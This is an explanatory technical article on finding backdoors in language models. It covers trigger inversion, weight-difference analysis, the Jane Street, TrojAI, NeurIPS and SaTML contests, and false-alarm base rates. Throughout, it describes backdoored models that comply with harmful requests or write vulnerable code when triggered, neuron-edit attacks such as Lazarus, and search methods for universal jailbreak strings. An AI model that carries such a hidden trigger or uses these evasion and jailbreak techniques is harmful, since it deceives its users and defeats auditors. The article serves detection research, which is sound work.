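In one run, the real trigger was the word SUDO, which made the model comply with harmful requests. An early guess, "fake weight loss drug", received a reward of 0.09. Later the model proposed SUDO followed by a meaningless string, which received 0.833, and finally SUDO alone, which received 0.975.

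Good guesses are so rare at first that training can fail to build on them. The researchers therefore store the best guesses and reuse them in later rounds. Without this store, one model generated the correct trigger 13 times during training but never converged on it.

They tested the method on five backdoors in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Poisoned examples made up 20% of the training data for one backdoor and 10% for the others. With five guesses per request, no model scored above 0.008 before the reinforcement learning, and afterwards the scores ranged from 0.54 to 1.00. The model with the lowest score had been trained with a trigger of one character repeated ten times. It produced five repetitions, which also activated the backdoor.

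Another of the five backdoors required four nonsense words in an exact order, and its training data included refusals when only some of them were present. Partial guesses should therefore have received little reward, yet the method recovered most or all of the phrase. This suggests the model was drawing on stored information about the trigger, not just building on near-misses.

The researchers then retrained the models to behave normally when the recovered triggers were present. Attack success rates fell from between 54% and 100% to about 5% or less. The same retraining with triggers from GCG, a widely used gradient search for prompts, left the rates between 36% and 100%. Retraining had side effects in some models. One model's score fell from 86.8 to 70.4 on a test of whether models wrongly refuse harmless requests.

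The investigator must know the target behaviour in advance, because the reward depends on recognising it. They also need the fine-tuning data, including the poisoned examples, to make the swapped pairs, and the reinforcement learning failed when the researchers left out the swapped-pair stage. A company that has unknowingly fine-tuned a model on a customer's poisoned data could meet the data requirement, but someone who downloads a finished model could not. Shen and colleagues also acknowledge that the training requires much more computation than traditional defences.

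*From Poisoned to Aware* tested only backdoored models, so it gives no false-alarm rate. The method would probably raise some false alarms, because training rewards any phrase that produces the suspected behaviour, whether or not an attacker planted it. During training, the coding model proposed many phrases that were not the inserted trigger but still made it write vulnerable code.

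## Comparing the suspect model with its original

Microsoft's scanner examines only the suspect model. An investigator who also has the original can subtract its weights from the suspect's. This cancels out whatever the two models share, including almost everything the suspect learned about language, and leaves only the changes made after the original's release. If someone planted a backdoor after that release, it has to be in the difference.

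### Subtracting the weights

A language model stores its weights in hundreds or thousands of matrices. For each one, the investigator calculates

$$
\Delta W = W_{\text{suspect}} - W_{\text{original}}
$$

If the difference between a matrix in the suspect model and the same matrix in the original is zero everywhere, nobody changed that matrix. The comparison therefore first shows which layers changed, and which parts of them. Matching matrices also confirm that the investigator has the right original, because two unrelated models are unlikely to share whole matrices.

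A single matrix can hold millions of weights, so the investigator needs a summary of each difference. Singular value decomposition rewrites it as a sum of simple pieces, from the strongest to the weakest:

$$
\Delta W = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^{\top}, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge 0
$$

The model uses a matrix by multiplying it by a vector $x$, a list of numbers that represents what the model has worked out so far about the text. The change therefore adds

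$$
\Delta W\,x = \sum_k \sigma_k\,(v_k \cdot x)\,u_k
$$

to the result. In each piece, the input direction $v_k$ determines which vectors the change responds to, the output direction $u_k$ is what it adds, and the singular value $\sigma_k$ is its strength. A backdoor has the same two parts, since it has to recognise a trigger and then push the output somewhere. The share of the change that belongs to piece $k$ is $\sigma_k^2$ divided by the sum of all the squares. With singular values of 9, 3 and 1, the first piece accounts for 81/91, or 89%, and the investigator can concentrate on that one.

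The investigator interprets a direction by comparing it with the vocabulary. In the early layers, $x$ is still close to the embedding of the current token, so the tokens whose embeddings have the largest cosine with $v_1$ suggest what the changed matrix responds to. In the late layers, comparing $u_1$ with the vectors that the model uses to score its next token suggests what the change affects in the output. The investigator ignores the sign of the cosine because reversing both $u_k$ and $v_k$ leaves their product the same. A cosine of large magnitude therefore indicates that a token is involved, but not whether the change makes it more or less likely.

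### Amplifying the difference

The investigator can also exaggerate the change and run the result:

$$
W(\alpha) = W_{\text{original}} + \alpha\,\Delta W
$$

An $\alpha$ of 0 gives the original model, 1 gives the suspect, and 5 gives a model with every change five times as large. The suspect model uses the changed weights on every prompt, but without the trigger their push towards the target behaviour is normally too weak to alter the text. Amplifying the changes may make that push strong enough to produce the behaviour without the trigger. The investigator gives the amplified model an empty or ordinary prompt and reads what it writes.

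Amplifying the differences between the suspect model and its original can reveal the backdoor's target behaviour to someone who has no idea what it might be. It does not reveal the trigger, and it amplifies the harmless effects of fine-tuning along with the backdoor.

### The practice model in the Jane Street challenge

In February 2026 the trading firm Jane Street invited the public to find the triggers in four backdoored models. One was a practice model with 7 billion parameters, and the other three were versions of DeepSeek-V3, an open model with 671 billion parameters. Entrants could download all the weights, but few had the hardware to run the large models, so Jane Street also provided an online service that returned the models' answers and internal activity.

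Jane Street did not name the original models, so entrants had to identify them. In *Warmup task*, posted on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, fremko reported that the practice model was a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Its attention weights and embeddings were identical to Qwen's. The only weights that differed were those of the MLPs, which process each token's vector separately. These weights made up 84 matrices, three in each of 28 layers.

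fremko first fed every token in the vocabulary to both models and measured how differently their MLP layers responded. No token stood out. To learn what that meant, fremko planted three triggers in another copy of Qwen and repeated the test. Two triggers made of a single emoji ranked in the top 0.3% of the vocabulary. The third was a passphrase of four invented words, which the model split into 11 common fragments, and their average score was 0.91 against a median of 0.87. A comparison token by token would therefore miss a longer trigger, and fremko concluded that the practice model had one.

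Amplification was more successful. SangeethKumar, another entrant in the same thread, tried a range of strengths, and others repeated the experiment:

| Strength $\alpha$ | What the practice model wrote |
|---|---|
| 0 | Ordinary answers, in which it called itself Qwen |
| About 2 | Claims to be Claude, Anthropic's model |
| 3 | The golden ratio, correct to 16 digits |
| About 5 | The golden ratio over and over, in one test with errors after four digits |
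| 10 | Mostly gibberish |

The claim to be Claude was a side effect. fremko had also seen it at normal strength and assumed that the fine-tuning data included answers written by Claude. An investigator who stopped at a strength of 2 could have mistaken it for the backdoor.

The golden ratio was a better clue because the model spelled it out in words, "one point six one eight", in reply to prompts unrelated to mathematics. In *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, an astrophysicist describes guessing that the trigger was also mathematical and trying other famous constants. When asked for the first 100,000,000 digits of pi, the original Qwen explained that this wasn't feasible, while the practice model recited the golden ratio.

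*Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* describes how two friends who entered together found pi without guessing. They used GCG, the gradient search for prompts, to look for inputs that would make the model produce the golden ratio. The search started from random tokens and arrived at phrases such as "Pi one" and "(pi extraordinarily". These worked as complete messages but often failed when placed before another question, so the pair repeated the search with various questions attached and found two triggers that also worked on new questions.

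They had also checked the golden ratio with a method that needs only the two models' output probabilities. They built texts by repeatedly choosing tokens to which the practice model assigned a much higher probability than Qwen did. After about 100 tokens, several of the best texts contained the golden ratio. Someone who can query both models but cannot download the suspect could use this method.

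According to Jane Street, the inserted trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, which may have been a poor trigger. In *Frequently Asked Questions / General Support*, a thread opened by Jane Street's ricsonc, an entrant reported sending the practice model between 11 and 16 digits of pi. The golden ratio appeared in 8 of about 1,200 randomly sampled answers, and never when the model always chose its most likely token. Casual mentions of pi did better. In this test, the inserted trigger worked less well than the ones the entrants had found, and the astrophysicist lost a good deal of time looking for something more exact.

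### Boards of O's and dots

The three large models differed from DeepSeek-V3 only in some of their attention weights. In the second model, Kruger (2026), in *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge*, counted 485 changed tensors (blocks of weights) out of 90,427. In the matrices that read the incoming text, the two friends found that the first piece of the decomposition accounted for 60% to 83% of the change.

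The astrophysicist spent most of a month on the large models' answers and internal activity before turning to their weights on the last day. The weight difference covered dozens of layers, so the astrophysicist looked for layers that had changed in similar ways by measuring the angles between the main directions of their changes. In the first large model, layers 3, 4 and 5 matched. The tokens most aligned with all three contained "O" or ".O".

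The astrophysicist gave the lists of tokens to Gemini, Google's language model, which produced a strong hypothesis within a few rounds. The test was a grid with the rows `.O.`, `OOO` and `...`. The suspect model responded by playing Conway's Game of Life, in which an empty cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive and a live cell survives if it has two or three. It went through the nine cells one by one, gave the number of O's around each and its next state, and then printed a new grid.

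Given the same grid, the second large model only commented on the diamond shape. The first model also answered normally when the words "Solve this:" came before the grid or when X's replaced the O's. The trigger was therefore a kind of pattern with many possible instances, which would have been hard to describe by searching for one fixed phrase.

Other entrants decomposed the same difference but interpreted the results differently. Kruger's list for the first model was also full of O's, dots and fragments of Chinese, Japanese and Korean characters. He dismissed them as noise because such tokens are common, and pursued "October", which led to a false solution. The two friends looked mainly at later layers and saw a theme of clean energy. Every ranking has a top token, whether or not that token is meaningful, so the list is only a source of prompts to try.

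Each technique worked on one model and disappointed on the other. When the astrophysicist decomposed the practice model's changes, most of the tokens looked like junk, apart from "point" in the last few layers. Kruger wrote afterwards that amplification would have exposed the Game of Life unambiguously. That seems doubtful, because the two friends amplified all the changed weights in the large models and got encyclopedia-like text in several languages. The practice model could recite its target, a fixed string, from an empty prompt, but a model that advances a Game of Life board needs a board as input.

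Jane Street announced the results on 12 May 2026. According to Kruger's summary of the announcement, about 15 of roughly 100 entrants found the practice trigger, three fully solved the first large model, and nobody identified the triggers of the other two, which Jane Street kept secret. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, by another entrant, gives the same results. Decomposing the weight difference was one of the three approaches that solved the first large model. Everyone had the correct original for the other two models and could use the same approach on them, but it was not enough to identify their triggers.

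### Reading the difference in many models

Results from four models give little evidence of how often such a comparison succeeds or raises a false alarm. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, measured both rates on Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model. The backdoored versions wrote code that sent web requests to the wrong address if the prompt contained a trigger phrase. For example, a request meant for billing.northwind.test went to billing.northwind.invalid.

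A script turns each weight difference into one page of text, without running any text through either model. Half of the page lists tokens that align with the main directions of change. These tokens were not enough by themselves. In three models that Bulut examined, the 16 strongest directions held only 15% to 19% of the change in a typical MLP matrix, because fine-tuning had altered the weights broadly. The directions showed both "test" and "invalid" in only 10 of 17 backdoored models.

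The other half of the page therefore uses the whole change in one place, the last MLP layer, whose output feeds almost directly into the choice of the next token. The script takes each token $a$ that occurs in the answers to six example tasks and passes its embedding $e_a$ through that layer in both models. Every token $j$ in the vocabulary then gets the score

$$
s_j(a) = e_j \cdot \Big(g \odot \big[F_{\text{suspect}}(e_a) - F_{\text{original}}(e_a)\big]\Big)
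$$

where $F$ is the layer and $g$ is a set of scaling factors that the model applies before choosing a token. For each $a$, the page lists the five tokens with the highest scores. On one backdoored model's page, the row for "test" begins with "invalid". The page also says how many of 22 clean fine-tuned models show the same effect, in this case none. These clean models let the reader discount whatever ordinary fine-tuning does.

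A large language model then reads the page and a short description of what the fine-tuning was supposed to change, and judges whether the suspect model does anything else that matters for security. The language model flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models, described the changed address correctly in all 40, and flagged 7 of 320 clean models. When Bulut deleted the rows that showed the backdoor, it flagged none of the 47. When the description listed the new address as intended, it flagged one. These answers identify the target behaviour but not the trigger phrase.

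The page worked less well on backdoors it was not designed for. The reader found 11 of the 16 that used a look-alike address, 6 of the 15 that added an extra request, and none of the 12 that changed a single character. The reader also found none of the 48 backdoors in LoRA adapters, small added matrices that many developers train instead of changing all the weights.

A comparison that needed less computation did at least as well. Bulut ran the original and the suspect on the six example tasks and listed the tokens that the suspect made more likely. With this list, the same reader flagged 46 of the 47 fully fine-tuned models and 41 of the 48 adapters. The tasks did not contain the trigger, so the backdoor must have made the wrong address slightly more likely even without it. Investigators who can safely run the suspect should probably start with this comparison. A more careful attacker might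 suppress this effect, but Bulut did not test an attacker who knew about either method.

### Choosing between two models

The problem is easier when the investigator has a clean twin, a model with the same fine-tuning but no backdoor. In earlier experiments, Bulut gave a leading language model the weights of such pairs and let it analyse them with its own code. It identified the backdoored model in all 17 pairs. When it judged each model alone, it flagged only 2 of the 17 backdoored ones. Comparing a model with its twin removes the effects of legitimate fine-tuning as well as those of the original training, but an investigator seldom has a twin.

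Even with a clean model for comparison, the investigator may need to know what sort of misbehaviour to look for. In a 2025 auditing game, one team trained two similar models, one with a hidden harmful behaviour, and a second team tried to identify which model had it. With image classifiers, the second team was right every time when it used adversarial attacks and received hints, but its other methods gave mixed results. Few of the methods could be applied to language models, and those that worked also depended on hints about the unwanted behaviour.

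### Edited neurons

An attacker can also plant a backdoor without fine-tuning the model. In November 2026 Microsoft researchers described Lazarus, an attack that alters fewer than ten rarely active neurons so that a trigger makes an AI agent issue the attacker's command. Microsoft had not seen anyone use it outside research.

A comparison with the original suits this kind of edit. As Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, reports, legitimate fine-tuning changes weights broadly, whereas implanted neurons involve large changes to a few weight vectors. An investigator can calculate the size of the change in each row of a matrix,

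$$
d_i = \lVert W_{\text{suspect},\,i} - W_{\text{original},\,i} \rVert_2
$$

and look for rows far above the rest. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) includes this check in a procedure for examining suspect models, and cautions that unusual weights alone do not establish malicious intent.

Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reported that advanced AI agents can identify such edits. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a Microsoft researcher, added that detecting them reliably requires comparing the model with the original weights. Microsoft therefore recommends comparing every model with its declared original before deployment and after each update.

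*Lazare, veni foras* (2026), the paper on the attack, describes tests in which two AI auditors examined one model at a time without access to the original. They could inspect the model's weights and run it. The tests used 114 edited models, all variants of three originals, and a set of unedited models for comparison. Astra, an OpenAI model, detected more of the edits than the other auditor. But Bulut reports that Astra wrongly flagged one of the 103 clean models and gave no verdict on the other 102, while the other auditor wrongly flagged two. False accusations were rare, but an auditor that gives no verdict on clean models can't tell an owner that a model is safe to use.

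*TrojanMaxxing* (2026) reports a better result without the original. An AI agent read the weights of vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, without being allowed to run them. It flagged every backdoored model and no clean one. Those backdoors were also direct edits to a small part of the weights, and they left traces an agent could recognise without a comparison, such as dormant channels that carried a signal to a few particular words. Microsoft's claim that reliable detection needs the original is therefore too strong for some edits, though requiring the original is sensible as a general policy.

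### When the original is missing or the change is everywhere

Backdoors planted by training leave fainter traces. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) tested whether leading language models could find a poisoned model from the printed weights without using code. They could often tell which model was suspicious but not what it did. One poisoned model was the clean model with a little extra training, so the two differed by small changes across all the weights. Astra mostly pointed to the weights for the token that ends a text and wrongly concluded that someone had trained the model to stop early.

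Without an original, there is no difference to decompose or amplify. In that case, the procedure in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* omits its comparison stage and relies on testing candidate triggers and examining the model's internal activity. The astrophysicist suggests decomposing the suspect's full weights instead, since the backdoor's tokens might still show up, but expects them to be harder to separate from the structure the model learned in its original training.

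An unverified original is also risky because it may already contain the backdoor. Subtracting one model from the other would then remove the backdoor along with everything else they share, leaving no sign of it in the difference. A supplier who controls both files could arrange this deliberately. The investigator therefore needs a copy from the original developer and some assurance that nobody altered it on the way.

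Broad fine-tuning makes a backdoor harder to find by comparison, even when the original is sound, because the backdoor may be a small part of a large change. Bulut's remedy, training clean models for comparison, requires suitable data and enough computing power to repeat the fine-tuning many times. All of Bulut's comparison models used the same kind of tasks and the same training settings as the suspects. A customer who doesn't know how a supplier trained its model could not match its training so closely, and Bulut did not test how well the method works when the comparison models are trained differently from the suspects.

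## How often the search succeeds in blind tests

Other researchers besides Bulut have tested their methods under favourable conditions. The people who build a scanner usually also plant the backdoors, pick the triggers and set the threshold for a verdict. The scanner may be tuned to their habits, such as how much data they poison or where they put the trigger, and may fail on a backdoor made by somebody else. FeatureRE and ICLScan, for example, did much worse in other researchers' tests than in their developers' own. In a blind test, someone else makes the models and keeps the answers secret until the search is over.

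### How TrojAI tested detectors

The largest blind tests come from TrojAI, a programme announced in 2019 and run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. IARPA's web page, *TrojAI*, describes the goal as software that detects backdoors quickly, accurately and robustly before anyone deploys the model. Four contractors led the teams that built detectors, while NIST and three other laboratories handled testing and evaluation.

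According to Reese and colleagues, the testers trained 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. The smallest had a few layers and the largest were language models with up to 9 billion parameters. Each round covered one kind of task. NIST published some of the models with the answers for teams to use in developing their detectors, and kept the rest on its own machines. Each team submitted its detector as a self-contained package, which NIST ran on the hidden models without a network connection. The teams had no access to those models, so they could not look for the backdoors by hand.

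Teams could submit a detector about every 12 hours, and might have used the returned scores to tune it to the hidden models. Most rounds had a separate holdout set of models to check for this. Later rounds also published fewer training models, in some cases only one clean and one backdoored.

Each detector reported a probability $p$ that a model had a backdoor. IARPA first ranked the detectors by cross-entropy, which for one model is

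$$
-\big[\,y \ln p + (1-y)\ln(1-p)\,\big]
$$

where $y$ is 1 for a backdoored model and 0 for a clean one. Lower is better, and a detector that always answers 0.5 scores 0.69. For a clean model, an answer of 0.999 costs 6.9 and an answer of 0.9 costs only 2.3, although both lead to the same wrong verdict. Teams learned to avoid extreme answers. In one malware round, a team achieved the lowest cross-entropy, 0.147, with a detector that could answer only 0 or 0.92. Another of its submissions was better at separating backdoored models from clean ones, but had a cross-entropy of 0.244.

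IARPA eventually made ROC-AUC the main measure. It depends only on how a detector ranks the models, and random guessing scores 0.5. An owner cannot use it to choose a threshold or to estimate how many false alarms to expect at that threshold.

### Trigger inversion against weight analysis

The best trigger inversion methods scored between 0.86 and 0.93 in the five image-classification rounds and between 0.92 and 0.95 in five text rounds. Scores depended a good deal on the details of the method, and another team's inversion method scored only 0.61 to 0.71 in three of the image rounds.

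The main alternative was weight analysis, which never runs the model. A team calculates statistics of the weights, such as their averages, extremes and singular values, and trains a classifier on models whose status it knows. In eight rounds, Reese and colleagues give scores for both approaches. The table shows the highest ROC-AUC for each:

| Round | Trigger inversion | Weight analysis |
|---|---|---|
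| Three language tasks, January 2022 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Finding objects in images, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Classifying images, September 2022 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Finding objects in images, February 2023 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| Game-playing agents, July 2023 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Game-playing agents, August 2023 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Detecting Android malware, November 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Detecting botnet traffic, February 2024 | 0.71 | 0.72 |

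These scores only partly support the view of Reese and colleagues that inversion was "arguably the most successful approach" in the competitive rounds, especially as models grew. Inversion was ahead in three rounds, weight analysis in two, and they tied in the other three. Some of the scores credited to inversion may not involve a trigger. The method described for the game-playing agents measures how strongly each part of the input affects the agent's decisions, and its developers say it does not explicitly invert a trigger.

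Inversion had a clear advantage when the models were more varied. A simple classifier trained on the raw weights scored 0.96 in the first object-detection round, which used two network designs and one dataset. The same kind of classifier scored at most 0.56 in the second round, which used three designs and several datasets.

Weight analysis also tends to become less accurate as models get larger. One team found this when they kept the dataset and type of trigger fixed. They explain that a large network can hold a backdoor in many small changes, none of which stands out. A larger network also yields more statistics, so the classifier needs more example models to learn from. The team warns that network designs differ in ways other than size, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate.

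Weight analysis did better on models fine-tuned from a common original, because subtracting the original exposed the change, while inversion did better on models trained from scratch. Once its classifier is trained, weight analysis usually takes much less computation, and one team analyzed a whole round of game-playing agents in about ten minutes. But it produces only a score, with no trigger that an owner could test.

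### Detectors that did not transfer

NIST ran the detectors from each of three consecutive image-classification rounds on the models from the other two. One team's third-round detectors did well on that round's models but poorly on those from the second and fourth. Another team's fourth-round detectors also did poorly on the two earlier rounds. But some fourth-round detectors from a team that included Purdue University also worked well on the second round and fairly well on the third.

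Several early submissions did much better on the published models than on the hidden ones, a sign that they had learned the peculiarities of the published models. Scores were not much better on the test set than on the holdout set, so the teams do not seem to have used repeated submissions to tune their methods to the test set.

Moving to another domain was harder still. Techniques that worked on images often failed on language, and adapting them took substantial work. Even switching from classifying images to finding objects in them made Neural Cleanse and similar scanners too slow. They needed an average of 50 hours per model, and the limit was ten minutes. The Purdue team cut the time to a few hundred seconds by dropping unpromising searches early.

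The testers also looked for the properties of a model that made detectors fail. Familiar network designs and datasets often made little difference. The learning rate, the batch size and the number of passes through the training data had significant effects, and an attacker who trains the model can choose all three.

### TrojAI's language-model rounds

The first round on large language models, in April 2024, had 12 hidden models. Four teams, including BAIT's, achieved a perfect ROC-AUC of 1.00. All the backdoors in that round worked more than 95% of the time, and some of the same detectors did far worse on less reliable backdoors.

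The next detection round, in October 2024, had 136 hidden models. The detectors scored below 0.6 on ROC-AUC and above 1.0 on cross-entropy, so answering 0.5 for every model would have given a better cross-entropy. Perfect scores on a dozen similar models were a poor guide to how the detectors would do on a larger set.

Reese and colleagues conclude that large language models make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible", because there are too many possible inputs and newer triggers can be abstract concepts or the context of a conversation. The October results support pessimism about the detectors available to TrojAI, but they don't show that every search is infeasible. Microsoft's scanner, published a few weeks after the final report, recovered many fixed trigger phrases, although mostly from models that Microsoft had poisoned itself.

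### The 2023 competition: working triggers but not the inserted ones

TrojAI mostly tested whether entrants could tell if a model had a backdoor, while the Trojan Detection Competition, held in 2023 with the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, required them to find the triggers. *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, 2024) describes the competition from the point of view of a team that came first with the smaller model and second with the larger.

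The organisers fine-tuned the 1.4-billion and 6.9-billion-parameter versions of Pythia, an open language model. They planted 1,000 triggers in each, ten for each of 100 target outputs. One trigger was the harmless-looking sentence "Investing a chunk of my income fully into magic leap.", which made the model write a command that would tamper with a computer's system files. Entrants received the weights of the original and backdoored models, all 100 outputs, and the triggers for 20 of those outputs. They had to find the other 800 triggers.

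The organisers scored entrants on how often their inputs produced the required outputs and on recall, meaning how closely those inputs matched the inserted triggers.

| | Inputs that worked | Recall of the inserted triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Straznickas and colleagues | 97% and 98% | No more than 17% |
| Random inputs | Not given | About 14–16% |

No entrant had a recall above 17%. Random text scored almost as well because some of its tokens matched the real triggers by chance. The top teams could make the model produce nearly any target output, but they still knew almost nothing about the trigger phrases the organisers had used.

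Straznickas and colleagues searched with GCG, the gradient method that two of the Jane Street entrants later used. It normally minimises the total loss over the tokens of the target output. But a model that always writes its most likely token will leave the target at the first token that isn't its top choice. The team therefore gave most weight to the worst token. If $\ell_i$ is the loss on the $i$-th of $n$ target tokens, they minimised

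$$
\frac{1}{\omega}\,\ln\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{\omega \ell_i}\Big)
$$

which approaches the largest single loss as $\omega$ increases. Suppose that one candidate trigger gives three target tokens losses of 0.5 each, and another gives them losses of 0.05, 0.05 and 1.2. The second candidate has the lower total, 1.3 against 1.5. But a loss of 1.2 means a probability of only 30%, so the model may well write something else at that point. With the first candidate, each token has a probability of 61% and is certain to be the top choice. The team also tuned the settings of the search, which cut the average time for each output from 120 seconds to 17.

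To find out why the search missed the inserted triggers, they then started it from those triggers. In the smaller of the final models, the search stayed at only about a third of them. It moved away from the rest because it found nearby phrases that produced the output more reliably. Fifty search steps reduced the loss by about 30%. A method that looks for the most effective input will usually miss an inserted trigger that isn't the most effective one, and more computing time won't help.

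Unlike the contestants, real investigators would not normally have a list of the target outputs or examples of the triggers, and they might not have the original model. But Straznickas and colleagues expect that deciding whether a model has been tampered with is much easier than recovering the exact trigger. The competition didn't test that, because every model in it had backdoors.

### The 2024 contest: searching for a universal jailbreak

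A contest at the 2024 security conference SaTML used a different kind of backdoor, which makes a model obey any harmful request. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes five versions of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, each with its own trigger. The organisers had trained the models to refuse harmful requests, but poisoned 25% of the training data so that they complied when a request ended with the trigger. The triggers included "ILoveAppleJuice" and a string of digits and punctuation.

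Entrants had to find a string of 5 to 15 tokens for each model. The organisers added it to about 2,300 secret test questions and used a separate model to score how safe the answers were. Lower scores meant more harmful answers. There were 12 valid entries, and three won prizes:

| Trigger used | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 12.0 |
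| Inserted | −12.0 | −7.1 | −5.9 | −5.2 | −7.5 | −37.7 |
| TML (first) | −7.0 | −7.0 | −5.6 | −7.1 | −6.7 | −33.4 |
| Krystof Mitka (second) | −5.8 | −6.5 | −4.9 | −5.2 | −7.3 | −29.7 |
| Cod (third) | −6.1 | −5.1 | −4.8 | −4.9 | 0.3 | −20.4 |

The top two entrants used the same shortcut. All five models came from one original, and each had seen its own trigger thousands of times in training. The entrants guessed that this had shifted the embeddings of the trigger's tokens, so they looked for tokens whose embeddings in one model differed most from those in the other four. For four of the models, this reduced the 32,001 tokens in the vocabulary to between 33 and 62 candidates. With 62 candidates, there are about 900 million possible five-token sequences, compared with more than $10^{22}$ with the full vocabulary. TML searched the possible sequences by changing one random token at a time and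 keeping any change that made the model's answers more harmful.

Mitka also used a hint from the organisers that some triggers were readable English. For the fifth model, only "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real" stood out. He guessed that "Global" and "ing" were missing and submitted "GlobalWarmingIsReal", which lacked only the trigger's final exclamation mark. He found the fourth model's trigger, "ILoveAppleJuice", exactly.

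TML found a stronger trigger for the same fourth model. This model often refused requests in nearly the same words, so TML used gradients to find tokens that made the refusal less likely. The resulting string scored −7.1, compared with −5.2 for the inserted trigger, and shared no tokens with it. Cod combined gradients with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mixes and alters the best candidates. Cod did not compare models, and its string for the fifth model barely worked.

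Rando and colleagues note that an investigator is unlikely to have several copies of a model with different backdoors. An investigator who has the original model could compare against that instead, but only if training changed the embeddings. In Jane Street's practice model the embeddings were identical to the original's, so the comparison would have revealed nothing. The heavy poisoning probably helped too, since earlier work had shown that 5% was enough for the attack. Entrants in Jane Street's 2026 contest had fewer such advantages, and nobody identified the triggers of two of its three large models.

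### A benchmark for recovering the inserted trigger

Hughes, Xing and colleagues, who built the ToxScreen collection of backdoored models, tested search methods on language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. In their tests, the investigator had the model's weights and knew what the attacker wanted, such as making the model stop refusing harmful requests, but had no training data.

The first search tested a long list of single tokens and phrases, one at a time, on harmful requests. The planted trigger often ranked near the top, with success rates above 90% in some models. However, many other tokens also worked, because the poisoning had made the models easier to jailbreak in general. In one Qwen model, the planted trigger ranked only in the middle.

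GCG produced many strings that defeated the refusals, but none was a planted trigger. A version that also rewarded changes to the model's internal signal for refusal produced even more effective strings, but it recovered none of the triggers either. A third method, which measures how sharply a token changes the model's reliance on the weights that carry out refusal, recovered 42% of the triggers. Hughes and colleagues reasoned that an ordinary jailbreak only weakens refusal, whereas a planted trigger disconnects it from those weights.

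The 42% may overstate what an investigator could achieve. The method scans a vocabulary for the trigger instead of composing one, and the list used in the single-token test included the planted triggers. A long phrase would not be on such a list. These results also come from fixed algorithms. The AI agents that examined the Lazarus and TrojanMaxxing models were scored on whether they flagged the right models, so those scores don't measure how often an agent can recover an inserted trigger.

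### What a flag is worth when backdoors are rare

About half of TrojAI's models had backdoors. The share among models that people download is unknown but presumably far smaller, so a positive result for one of those models would be much more likely to be a false alarm.

Microsoft's scanner makes a useful example. It caught 36 of 41 fixed-output backdoors, or 88%, and flagged none of 13 clean models. That does not mean its false-positive rate is zero. If the true rate is $f$, the chance of no false alarms in 13 clean models is $(1-f)^{13}$. This chance falls to 5% when

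$$
f = 1 - 0.05^{1/13} \approx 0.21.
$$

At 95% confidence, the scanner could therefore wrongly flag up to 21% of clean models, since a scanner with that error rate would still pass this test one time in 20.

Now suppose that 1 model in 1,000 has a backdoor. The probability that a flagged model really has one is

$$
\frac{0.001 \times 0.88}{0.001 \times 0.88 + 0.999 \times f}.
$$

For 100,000 models, of which 100 have a backdoor, the results are:

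| False-positive rate | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21% | 88 | About 20,600 | 0.4% |
| 1% | 88 | About 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 88 | About 100 | 47% |

If half the models had backdoors, as in TrojAI, the same scanner would be right about 81% of the time at a false-positive rate of 21%, and 99% of the time at a rate of 1%.

Microsoft's scanner may wrongly flag well under 21% of clean models, but a rate that high is realistic for a detector with a good ROC-AUC. Suppose a detector has a ROC-AUC of 0.92, as inversion did in several TrojAI text rounds, and its scores for clean and backdoored models follow normal distributions of equal width. A threshold that catches 88% of the backdoored models would then also flag about 21% of the clean ones.

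Testing more clean models is the only way to establish a low false-alarm rate. A developer would need to test 299 clean models without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. If 1 model in 1,000 has a backdoor, the developer would need about 3,400 to show that a flagged model is more likely to have a backdoor than not.

An owner can also put the flagged models through a second test. Suppose that test also caught 88% of backdoors and flagged 1% of clean models, and its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. A model flagged by both would then have an 89% chance of being backdoored. Two scanners that search for the same kind of input would make related mistakes, because both could flag a clean model with an accidental weakness.

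## Telling a planted trigger from an accidental one

When a scanner wrongly flags a clean model, it has often found an input that does change the model's answers. Because clean models can have these accidental weaknesses, called natural trojans, an owner who finds a working trigger still needs to know whether someone planted it. In *EX-RAY*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) argue that nobody should use a model with a planted backdoor, but that an owner can keep using a model with a natural trojan if they are careful. They also found planted backdoors easier to remove. An attacker can still find and exploit a natural trojan, using the same search methods as an investigator.

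### What else can act like a trigger

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) note in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that adding a small picture of a tennis ball to an unrelated photograph can make a classifier trained on ImageNet label the photograph "tennis ball". Similarly, adding antlers to an image can make a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 label it "deer". Nobody tampered with either dataset. The classifiers learned a true association and rely on it too heavily, so these are natural trojans.

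A universal adversarial input is a pattern computed to push many different inputs towards a wrong answer. It need not resemble anything in the training data. Some of the strings that defeated refusals in Hughes and colleagues' tests but matched no planted trigger were probably universal adversarial inputs. In *Securing Code Understanding*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied accidental triggers in models that process computer code. They trace natural trojans to correlations in the training data, and adversarial inputs to a model's sensitivity to artificial changes. In practice the two are hard to separate, because Chen and colleagues also found their natural triggers by optimisation. One of these triggers, the variable name "Token_word_TYPE_Operation_Choice", made a model accept faulty code as sound, though it doesn't look like a name many programmers would choose.

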